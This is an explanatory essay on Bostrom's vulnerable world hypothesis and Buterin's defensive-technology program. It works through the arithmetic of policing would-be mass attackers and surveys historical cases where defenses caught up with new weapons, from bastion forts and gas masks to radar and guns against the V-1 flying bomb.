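# Civilization-Destroying Technologies and Whether Defense Can Neutralize Them

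## What is a civilization-destroying technology, and what would it mean to neutralize one?

A civilization-destroying technology is an invention that ruins the society that makes it, unless that society takes unusual precautions. No clear case is known so far, but the possibility bears on political questions such as how closely states should watch their citizens and how much authority anyone should have over states. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote the main work on the subject while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that general protection against such inventions would require far stronger policing and world governance than exist today. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, hopes instead for technology that makes people harder to hurt without giving central authorities more power.

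### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Gray balls do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a gray ball because they turned out to need kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. A ball cannot be put back once drawn, since if one group suppresses a discovery, another will eventually make it. Bostrom thinks luck, rather than wise policy, explains why no one has drawn a black ball yet. He admits that the comparison is crude, because researchers often have some idea of what they are about to discover.

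Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so a black ball could be a machine, a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology. He knows of no human civilization destroyed by its own inventions. European ships and weapons were arguably a black-ball event for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". The hypothesis is therefore a claim about what happens if invention continues and the political order stays roughly as it is, not a prediction of doom.

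Bostrom calls this political order the semi-anarchic default condition and gives it three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act. Murder, for example, still happens although every state forbids it. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, meaning that no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when they believe their vital security is at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a very few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

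Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, and output recovered most of the loss within a few years. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 were far below either threshold.

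Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well short of human extinction. He wants to know when a danger would be bad enough to justify measures that most people would otherwise refuse, and someone who distrusts government surveillance might accept a good deal of it to prevent the loss of whole regions. He mentions a stricter version, about extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but does not use it.

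Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers the question worth asking even without an answer. He also proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Both hypotheses could be true. If some future invention will kill two billion people but none will ever end civilization altogether, the world is vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's.

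### Who does the damage, and why

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the individuals or small groups who want to cause it, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", are enough to devastate civilization. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people who each destroyed one city would cause this devastation, and so would a single small team with a pathogen able to kill billions.

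In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, do the damage for ordinary reasons. Suppose either of two nuclear rivals could survive almost unharmed by striking first. Each then has a reason to strike before the other does, even if neither wants a war.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain a little from doing something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation without requiring a powerful actor. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which ordinary driving and heating would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

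In a Type-0 vulnerability, well-meaning people freely choose to use a technology that carries a hidden risk, because they wrongly believe that its benefits outweigh its harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that sets off a chain reaction, turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter called "strange matter". Physicists have concluded that the chance of this is negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake.

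These types describe situations more than devices. A pathogen that any fanatic could make would be a Type-1 vulnerability, while a biological weapon that gave rival states a reason to attack first would be Type-2a. Accidents also fall under different types. If scientists know that a test carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and run it only because they fear an enemy will get there first, Bostrom counts the case as Type-2a, because the rivalry causes the problem. He reserves Type-0 for disasters that better coordination would not have prevented. So people can know which technology is dangerous without yet knowing what to do about it.

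### Closing a vulnerability and stabilizing it

The vulnerability created by an easily made bomb begins when somebody discovers how to make it. Bostrom says it could end in two ways. People might develop a reasonably affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or they might lose the capability to produce the explosions. Losing the capability would offer limited reassurance, because a society that had forgotten how to build bombs could still have many finished ones. If protection is impossible and the capability survives, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom thinks protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

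The defense must be affordable, because one that works in a laboratory but costs more than the world can pay does not neutralize the technology. Neutralizing a technology therefore depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much it costs to do harm compared with how much it costs to prevent or limit that harm.

Stabilization, by contrast, changes the political order around a dangerous capability. The capability remains, and protection against it may be as poor as ever. For instance, states might become able to stop nearly every would-be bomber, or a world authority might become able to forbid a first strike and enforce the ban. Such arrangements keep the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe, but only for as long as they hold.

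A black-ball technology could therefore become harmless in either way, and Bostrom and Buterin differ over how far the first can go. An observation by Nielsen helps the case for closing. He came to think that the existence of "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap and immensely destructive methods, depends partly on contingent facts about the world, and not only on the laws of physics and a civilization's tools, as he had first thought. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already make antibodies against it. Some facts of this kind can be changed.

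### The possible responses

Five kinds of response recur in this debate, and they act at different points between a person's or government's decision to do harm and the harm itself.

Defense blocks or limits the harm once somebody has acted. Examples include vaccines, air filters and missile interceptors. An effective defense works even if nobody knows who the attacker is or what they want, which makes it attractive against the apocalyptic residual.

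If a disaster isn't prevented, redundancy keeps enough people, food and industry out of its reach for civilization to continue. Buterin treats this as a branch of defense. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls resilient infrastructure the most underrated defensive technology in the large-scale physical world, arguing that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. Redundancy is still worth distinguishing from other defenses, because an interceptor helps only if it stops the weapon it was built for, whereas a town that can feed itself is better off after a war, a pandemic or a failed harvest.

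Deterrence influences an attacker's choice by threatening consequences such as prison or retaliation. It can only work on someone who cares about those consequences. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive Type-1 technology even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

Preventive policing stops an act after someone has decided to attempt it but before it does damage. Bostrom's standard is much stricter than that of ordinary police work, which mostly catches people afterwards. Surveillance and interception must be so reliable that almost no forbidden attempt succeeds. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, stopping 99 percent of attempts would not be enough.

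Global governance constrains states. Domestic policing does not help when the government itself has a reason to attack, or when a state could enforce an environmental rule perfectly but prefers not to adopt it and leaves others to bear the harm.

Defense and redundancy can close or at least shrink a vulnerability by reducing the damage the technology can do. Policing and global governance can stabilize one. Deterrence fits neither description well, because between two nuclear powers it can remove the incentive that makes a situation Type-2a without blocking missiles or requiring an authority above the two states.

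Bostrom considers two further routes to stabilization and expects little from either. Giving up technological development would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks would be harmful enough to count as an existential catastrophe itself. Changing people's motives might help when only a few governments have to become more peaceable, but against some Type-1 technologies, the number of people willing to cause destruction would have to fall to zero. He therefore argues that a *general* ability to stabilize the world, whatever technologies are invented, would require much stronger policing and governance. He offers this as one reason to build such powers but doesn't claim that it outweighs the reasons against, the most obvious of which is the risk of tyranny.

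The argument depends on the word "general", because nobody can promise in advance that a defense will exist against a weapon nobody has yet imagined. But a particular danger may still have an adequate defense, in which case the drastic measures are unnecessary for that danger.

### Protection first

Differential technological development is the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom's 2019 statement of it draws on his 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. The order of arrival matters even if every possible technology is eventually invented. Suppose that a new weapon brings a 1 percent chance of devastation each month until a defense is ready. The total risk is about 21 percent if the defense takes two years and about 11 percent if it takes one. Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology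 development*, extend the idea from defenses to safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. They cite low-emission technology as a safer option that societies already promote, and they argue that the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Bostrom states that the principle cannot by itself solve a problem in which destruction keeps the advantage however far technology advances.

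Buterin introduced the closely related d/acc program in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where the "d" could stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" stood for acceleration. In his *d/acc* (2025), the full name was "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The goal is to build technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities, which Buterin regards as a frequent source of danger themselves. The 2023 essay divides the work into four fields. The two physical fields are large-scale protection, which includes resilient infrastructure, and protection against disease. The two information fields differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers the clear cases, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet, and "info defense" covers the disputed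 ones, such as misinformation.

Nielsen sees considerable overlap between Bostrom's principle and Buterin's program, but thinks neither man has solved the problem of making protection profitable. Much of safety is a public good, in the way that everyone in a building breathes the filtered air regardless of who paid for the filter. Markets as they now work supply too little of such goods.

The two men disagree less about protective technology than their reputations suggest. Bostrom recommends extra support for outbreak monitoring, public health capacity and better air filtration, all of which would fit on a d/acc list. He thinks it may be prudent to begin with such partial measures before trying anything as sweeping as universal surveillance, but he warns that they cover "only special subsets of scenarios" and that the protection might be temporary.

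## Could anything short of policing stop cheap, easily made nuclear bombs?

Protective technology could do very little against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, so such a bomb is a good test of what governments could do without watching everyone. Bostrom imagines one in an alternative history that begins with real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, Szilard also realizes that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He could try to keep this secret. If it got out, governments could try to remove the ingredients, block the explosions, punish the bombers or move people out of the cities.

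### What makes real bombs hard

The obstacle to making nuclear bombs cheaply and easily is the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a kiloton of explosive yield, equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT, would cost only about $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. The American B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, cost even less per kiloton, roughly $8,000 in 2023 money. Design isn't much of an obstacle. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that someone who already had the plutonium could build a crude bomb with explosives and goods from a hardware store.

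Because this material is scarce, governments can guard it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom would discourage research on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because enrichment that needed less energy or a smaller plant would weaken the main barrier to making bombs, which is the scarcity of the material.

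An easily made nuclear bomb would be one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin". Nielsen argues that such a recipe could exist even though no accident has revealed it, because accidents try out only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, and anyone who learned enough chemistry to light the sand could set much of the planet on fire. A world could therefore contain a recipe for ruin for a long time without anyone suspecting it. The example gives no evidence about whether Earth has one.

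### Secrecy and control of materials

The real Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. In Bostrom's alternative history, his colleagues would probably keep publishing unless he told them why they should stop, and anyone he told could leak the reason. If he persuaded President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, people everywhere would infer that physics contained something terrible. Dismissed physicists would try to guess what it was, some would guess correctly, and a few of those would want to impress their friends by telling them. Foreign scientists would find the method even without a leak. In reality, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States used one, and Bostrom accepts a historian's judgment that without spies it would have needed only another year or two.

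Secrecy would probably fail even if everyone who knew the secret meant well. Suppose 300 physicists know it, and each has a 1 percent chance of concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. When many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone, the person with the most mistaken judgment may decide for everybody. His real example is from the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

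Governments could instead restrict the ingredients, as they do with plutonium. They couldn't ban metal, because civilization depends on it. They could stop glass production and confiscate windows and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom thinks governments would probably find the political will for such measures only after several cities had been destroyed. Enforcement would then require paid informants, frequent raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and severe punishments, possibly including execution on the spot. Controlling the materials would therefore still require harsh policing, and many cities would be ruined or abandoned anyway. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any longer.

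### Shields, interceptors and punishment

Hitch and Capron (1952), two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, studied how the United States might protect itself from Soviet hydrogen bombs. In *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, they estimated that ordinary communal blast shelters would cost about $150 per person. With enough warning, the shelters would reduce deaths from a 5-megaton bomb by a third, but deaths from a 25-megaton bomb by less than 10 percent. In densely built districts, firestorms could kill the people inside. A strong air defense might cost $10 billion a year, then about 3 percent of national output. Hitch and Capron thought the country could afford this defense but doubted it would work against a sneak attack by unconventional means.

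The easy bomb would be much harder to intercept. A Soviet bomber had to fly past radar stations, but someone could assemble an easy bomb in a rented apartment without passing any detectors or alerting the neighbors. Port guards can check for the radiation that plutonium gives off, but glass, metal and batteries are common in luggage. Guards could not recognize them as parts of a bomb unless they knew what the owner intended to do with them.

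Threats of punishment would stop some attackers, such as extortionists, who want to be free to spend the ransom. But a threat works only on people who think they may get caught, care about what the state can take from them, and are calm enough to weigh the two. Most of those people drop out once the state makes its threat, so a harsher threat would do little to stop the attackers who remain. The September 11, 2001 attackers had already accepted death. A person who is delusional or wants to die may be just as hard to frighten, and a lone bomber has no country to retaliate against.

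### Moving people out of the cities

If nobody can stop the bombs, people could still spread out so that no single bomb could kill a million of them. American scientists, including Szilard, took this idea seriously after Hiroshima. According to the newspaper report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he told a Senate committee that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to relocate its industry and population. He thought the Soviet Union could do it in two or three years.

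In April 1946 the economists Jacob Marshak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller published a plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to disperse America's cities. According to the bookseller Ptak (2010), who considers it an unspeakably bad idea, they wanted to empty every American city of more than 50,000 people and resettle the inhabitants in new towns along a grid of lines. They proposed building 20 million homes and moving industry underground where possible. They expected the work to take ten years and cost about $200 billion, close to a year of national output at the time. The towns would be "ribbons" one mile wide and many miles long, so that a bomb, which destroys a circle, would hit only a short stretch of each.

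Szilard's papers contain several memoranda on the same question, filed as *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries*, which reach different conclusions. In one, Klein estimated that dispersal would cost $132 billion in prewar prices: $43 billion for housing, $59 billion for private industrial and commercial buildings, and $30 billion for public ones. If the work were spread over a decade, the yearly cost would be less than a third of what the country had spent each year on munitions and construction at the peak of the war. He concluded that Americans could rebuild their cities and still consume more than ever before, and that the work would help maintain full employment.

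The sociologist Louis Wirth was more worried about the politics of dispersal. He calculated that the country would need 286 new cities if none could have more than 100,000 people, and 703 if the limit were 50,000. Families and factory owners could not sensibly choose a site without knowing where others were going, so the government would need almost total control over the choice. It would have to keep that control indefinitely, because people would otherwise drift back together. Wirth thought this would require either major changes to the Constitution or a permanent state of emergency, and he preferred to put all the effort into international control of the bomb. Like a ban on glass, dispersal would require a far more powerful state than the existing one.

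In another memorandum, an unnamed author compared the cost of new towns with the cost of new bombs and concluded that "there is no escape". If the 66 million Americans in towns of 10,000 or more all moved to towns of exactly 10,000, an attacker would need about 6,600 bombs, one for each town. Twenty plants could make 1,000 bombs a year, and the author expected the plants to cost about $5 billion altogether. Even a milder dispersal, to cities of 100,000, would cost $200 billion and realistically take 25 years.

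No government tried to empty the cities, but the United States did adopt a much smaller program to disperse industry. Peter Galison, in *War against the Center* (2001), traces it to the officials who had assessed the bombing of Germany and found that factories were hard to destroy once the Germans scattered them. By August 1944, half of the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt had moved elsewhere, and production of aircraft frames rose that year despite the raids. In August 1951, two years after the first Soviet nuclear test, President Truman announced a national policy of industrial dispersion. The government offered tax relief, loans and defense contracts to companies that built new plants 10 to 20 miles from crowded or heavily industrial districts. By mid-1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax relief. Galison also sees fear of the bomb among the motives for the interstate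 highways, although he accepts that housing shortages, property prices and racial tension were already pushing people toward the suburbs.

The hydrogen bomb made dispersal much less useful. The 1946 plan assumed bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, though Teller himself expected later bombs to easily surpass those used in the war, according to Time's *The New Improved Attack*. In 1952 Hitch and Capron judged a general dispersal "not feasible". If the United States spent all its output beyond current consumption on dispersal, by 1960 it would have a dispersed economy somewhat smaller than the existing one. The Soviet Union could then cancel the benefit by building more bombs, which were cheap. The record of a 1960 congressional hearing, quoted in Ptak (2015), states that "there is no active program of dispersion".

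### How many attackers, and how much damage

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would ignore any threat. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200, and they wouldn't need to know each other or agree on anything.

The 15 percent threshold for devastation is 1.23 billion deaths. If each bomb kills a million people, 1,230 bombs would reach it, which is 15 percent of the 8,200 attempts. Keeping deaths at the threshold would therefore require stopping the other 85 percent. The required share depends heavily on how many people each bomb kills.

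| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed to kill 1.23 billion | Share of 8,200 attempts to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | None |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 85 percent |
| 10 million | 123 | 98.5 percent |
| 100 million | About 12 | About 99.85 percent |
| 1.23 billion or more | 1 | All |

A Type-1 vulnerability can therefore arise when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or when extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. Bostrom illustrates the difference with two projects of equal difficulty. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. The 8,200 attackers could form at most 1,640 such teams. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, 82 million people would die, or 1 percent of humanity. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this amounts to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately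 easy bio-doom", five people working for a year can produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom would expect that to destroy civilization within a few years.

With such a pathogen, every attempt has to fail. Suppose that each of the 8,200 attackers can act alone, that the attempts are independent, and that the probability of stopping each one is *p*. The chance of stopping them all is then *p* to the power of 8,200. For that chance to reach 90 percent, *p* must be 0.9 to the power of 1/8,200, or 99.9987 percent, which allows about one failure in 78,000 attempts. Police who stopped 99.99 percent of attempts would have only a 44 percent chance of stopping them all. If each attempt needed a team of five, the required *p* would fall only slightly, to 99.994 percent.

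Dispersal works better against lone bombers than it did against the Soviet Union, which could have built another bomb for each new town, because spreading people out does not create more lone bombers. Suppose that everyone lived in towns of 10,000 and no bomb was large enough to reach two towns. If all 8,200 attackers each destroyed one town, they would kill 82 million people, far below the threshold. But if each attacker used the cheap ingredients to build ten bombs, the toll would be 820 million, or 10 percent of humanity. The world would also have to give up its cities well before the danger appeared, since even the optimists of the 1940s thought the move would take ten years. Distance also offers much less protection against a contagious disease.

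### What the sums leave out

A million deaths per bomb is probably too high an average. Hitch and Capron estimated what 5-megaton bombs would do to Soviet cities without warning, shelters or evacuation. The first five bombs would kill 6.9 million people, but fifty would kill only 22.4 million, because the later ones would fall on smaller cities. That averages less than half a million deaths per bomb, even though each bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Cities are larger now, but only several hundred have more than a million people, so most of the 8,200 bombers would have to attack smaller places or cities that had already been bombed.

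A bomber who uses a timer and escapes can try again. If the police catch the bomber in 85 percent of attempts, each bomber sets off an average of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, bombs before capture. The total rises from 1,230 bombs to about 1,450, and the police have to stop 87 percent of attempts to bring deaths back to the threshold. With the pathogen, the bigger problem is that new attackers keep appearing. A defense with a 90 percent chance of working for one year has only a 35 percent chance of working for ten.

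The calculations also assume that each attempt is independent, but a trick that got one bomber past the police would probably work for the next.

The largest omission is the economy. People would flee the cities after the first few explosions, which would reduce the deaths from later bombs. But cities produce most of the world's output, and much of the world's trade passes through them. A long, deep slump also counts as devastation, and a few dozen bombs might be enough to cause one. If police stopped 85 percent of the attempts, 1,230 bombs would still go off, and it's hard to see how the world economy could survive that. If bombs were easy to make, police would therefore have to stop well over 85 percent of attempts to prevent devastation, though nobody can say how much more.

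### Is one in a million the right number?

Nobody has counted the people who would use such a bomb, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual." He argues that human character varies so much that, in a large enough population, someone will be willing to do almost anything, however cruel or self-defeating. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives for destroying a city. The first attack would also make the idea familiar to everyone. Bostrom sees many of the same motives in malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down vital city services for ransom, although he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

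Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, and al-Qaeda are the best-known groups that sought such weapons. Bostrom points out that both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Aum killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. So some organizations are willing to kill on a huge scale, and technical difficulty has held them back. But two organizations over several decades are weak evidence of how many individuals would do the same if the work were easy. The share could be one in a million or far lower.

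For the bombs, the share of people who would attack matters a great deal. If each attacker kills a million people, unopposed attackers reach the threshold only if they make up at least one person in 6.7 million. If they are one in ten million, there are 820 of them, and they kill at most 10 percent of humanity.

Very few people want a global catastrophe. Most terrorists claim to fight for somebody, and a plague that killed billions would kill many of al-Qaeda's own supporters. This is a strong objection to the pathogen scenario but a much weaker one to the bomb scenario, because someone can want to destroy a city without wanting to end civilization. The word "apocalyptic" is slightly misleading here, since most of the bombers could have fairly ordinary hatreds, each with a different target, and together do the same total damage.

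The same uncertainty appears if a yearly rate replaces the fixed number of attackers. If *E* people are able to destroy a civilization, and each has a probability *P* of doing it in any given year, the civilization can expect to last about 1/(*E* × *P*) years. If each person's chance is one in a million per year, that is 100 years when 10,000 people have the ability and one year when a million do. There is no good evidence for the value of *P*, so it may be more useful to calculate how low it would have to be. For a civilization to expect to last 1,000 years alongside a million people who could end it, each of them must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so.

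Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, the number of people with such motives, would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to destroy civilization could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the residual makes a difference only if that number lies between the old size and the new one. Even if the residual were a thousand times smaller than he supposes, it would still include about eight people. Eight bombers might kill eight million people, and civilization would continue. If the same eight people had the pathogen, a 90 percent chance of escaping disaster would require a 98.7 percent chance of stopping each of them.

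## When has defense caught up with a new weapon?

Shields and interceptors would do little against a bomb that anyone could make from household goods. But several real weapons also looked unstoppable at first, and defenders caught up with most of them. Siege cannon, poison gas, submarines, bombers and flying bombs all lost much of their advantage, some within weeks and others only after decades. Still, defenders rarely stopped every attack, and attackers usually found another way to do harm.

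### Forts against cannon

When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, he brought wheeled bronze guns that fired iron balls. The guns quickly knocked down medieval town walls, which were tall and fairly thin because they had been built to stop attackers with ladders. The castle of Monte San Giovanni fell in eight hours, though according to tradition it had once held out for seven years.

A cheap remedy appeared within six years. In 1500 the people of Pisa dug a ditch and piled up a bank of earth behind their stone wall. French and Florentine troops broke through the wall but could not get past the bank. Over the next few decades Italian engineers developed such improvisations into the angled bastion fort. Its walls were low and thick, with packed earth behind them to absorb the shot. At each corner stood a bastion, a platform shaped like an arrowhead, whose guns could fire along the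 neighboring walls so that attackers could not shelter beneath them. Taking a well-fortified town again meant months of digging or starving out the inhabitants.

The new forts were very expensive. The papal government gave up a plan for eighteen bastions around Rome in 1542, after finding that one would cost 44,000 ducats. Siena spent so heavily on fortifications that it had little left for soldiers, and it surrendered in 1555 with the work unfinished. Attackers also improved their methods. At Maastricht in 1673, the French engineer Vauban dug long trenches parallel to the walls and joined them with zigzag trenches, so his men and guns could move up under cover. The town surrendered in about two weeks.

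### Masks against gas

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine across six kilometers of the Allied front. The soldiers there had no masks, and many fled. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners, but their commanders saw the attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready to exploit it. When the Germans used gas again two days later, Canadian troops with improvised protection lost only a little ground. The British army issued a treated cotton pad in May and 2.5 million chemically soaked flannel hoods in June.

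Protecting soldiers against chlorine was easier than preparing for the gases that might follow. According to Jones's *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*, by July 1915 British designers wanted a single mask that would work against a list of possible gases, which at one point exceeded 70. They correctly guessed that phosgene would come next and had a suitable hood in use when it did, in December. The small box respirator, which all British troops had by January 1917, drew air through a canister of charcoal and chemical granules that could trap many different gases.

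Between December 1915 and August 1916, German gas clouds caused 4,204 British casualties, of whom 24 percent died. After the new respirator became standard, the Germans released no more such clouds against the British, though they kept using them against the French for nearly a year. In July 1917 they introduced mustard gas, which can contaminate the ground for days and burns the skin as well as the eyes and lungs, so a mask that covered only the face was not enough protection. By one British count, mustard gas caused 88 percent of all British gas casualties in the war, although only 2 or 3 percent of its victims died. Part of the drop in the death rate came from the gas itself, which disabled far more people than it killed.

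Masks also only helped soldiers who kept them on. A British doctor investigated 384 men poisoned in two nights of mustard shelling in March 1918. About 15 percent had not worn a mask at all, and 44 percent had taken theirs off at times, some of them because they had to shout orders or see through a gun sight. Defense kept gas from deciding the war, but gas still caused 496,000 casualties among French, German, British and American forces, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016).

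### Submarines and bombers

In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of merchant shipping, a rate that Britain could not have survived for long. The British navy had resisted grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys, partly because a convoy seemed a bigger target. But the ocean is so large that forty ships sailing together are hardly easier to find than one ship alone. A submarine that might have met forty ships one after another now usually met none. If it did find the convoy, it could sink only a few ships before the escorts attacked it. Once convoys became widespread, they lost fewer than one in a hundred of their ships.

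In the Second World War the Germans adapted by gathering submarines into packs and attacking on the surface at night, when sonar was of little use. They sank more than 1,100 ships in 1942. The Allies responded with short-wave radar that fitted into aircraft and that German receivers at the time could not detect. They also used long-range planes and small aircraft carriers to cover the middle of the Atlantic. Submarines still sank more than 100 ships in March 1943, but in May the Germans lost about 40 submarines, and Admiral Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic.

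Bombers inspired even greater fear. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". His claim was reasonable at the time because a bomber could reach its target before fighters had taken off and climbed to its height, and no country could keep enough fighters in the air all day. In 1937 British planners expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war.

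In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt showed that reflected radio waves could detect an aircraft miles away. By 1940 a chain of coastal radar stations gave about twenty minutes' warning, and controllers used it to send fighters to the right place. Most German bombers still reached their targets, but an air force that loses 5 percent of its planes on each raid and can't replace them has only 36 percent left after twenty raids. The Germans lost more than 1,700 aircraft in the summer and autumn of 1940 and largely gave up daylight bombing.

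The Germans switched to bombing at night, when British fighters could rarely find them, and killed more than 40,000 civilians by May 1941. Britain's defenses took several more years to catch up at night. In early 1944, German night raiders over England had a higher loss rate than British bombers over Europe, according to *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948), the report of the air marshal then in charge of Britain's air defenses. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the number planners had expected to die in two months. Better defense explains part of the difference, but the planners had also greatly overestimated how deadly bombing would be.

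### Guns against the flying bomb

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying nearly a ton of explosive. British intelligence knew roughly what was coming by late 1943, and Allied bombers wrecked many of the first launching sites. The Germans replaced them with simpler ones that were harder to hit. The attack began on June 13, 1944, and soon about 100 bombs a day were coming within range of the defenses. In the first five weeks, the bombs killed about 3,000 people and seriously injured 10,000.

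The V-1 was hard to shoot down, even though it couldn't dodge. It flew too high for light guns, and too low and fast for the crews of heavy guns to aim in time. Fighters were barely faster than the bomb, even after mechanics stripped off their armor and polished their surfaces, and over land a pilot had about five minutes to catch one before it reached the guns. Some pilots slid a wing under the bomb's wing and tipped it over. Pilots and gunners also got in each other's way, and Hill noticed that they were starting to distrust each other.

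On July 13 he ordered all the guns to the coast without asking his superiors. About 23,000 men and women moved with them, and the heavy guns were in action again by dawn on July 17. On the coast the radar had a clear view out to sea, and gunners and pilots had separate areas. The gunners could also use shells with proximity fuzes, tiny radio devices that set off the shell when it passed close to a target. Inland, a shell that missed would have endangered people below. New American radar sets, which had begun to arrive in late June, helped aim the guns.

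In the first six days after the move, 204 of 473 bombs reached London, a worse result than in the last week of the old arrangement. But the gunners improved quickly, and on August 28 only four of 97 approaching bombs reached London. The percentages below come from the counts in *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the British official history.

| Period | Bombs observed | Brought down by guns | Brought down by all means | Reached London |
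|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to July 15, 1944 | 2,934 | 9 percent | 42 percent | 43 percent |
| July 16 to September 5, 1944 | 3,791 | 32 percent | 59 percent | 28 percent |
| September 16, 1944 to January 14, 1945 | 638 | 52 percent | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| March 3 to 29, 1945 | 125 | 70 percent | 73 percent | 10 percent |

The guns were only part of the reason for the improvement in the last column. From September to January the Germans launched the bombs from aircraft over the North Sea, and many went astray. Of the 235 that got past the defenses in that period, only 66 hit London.

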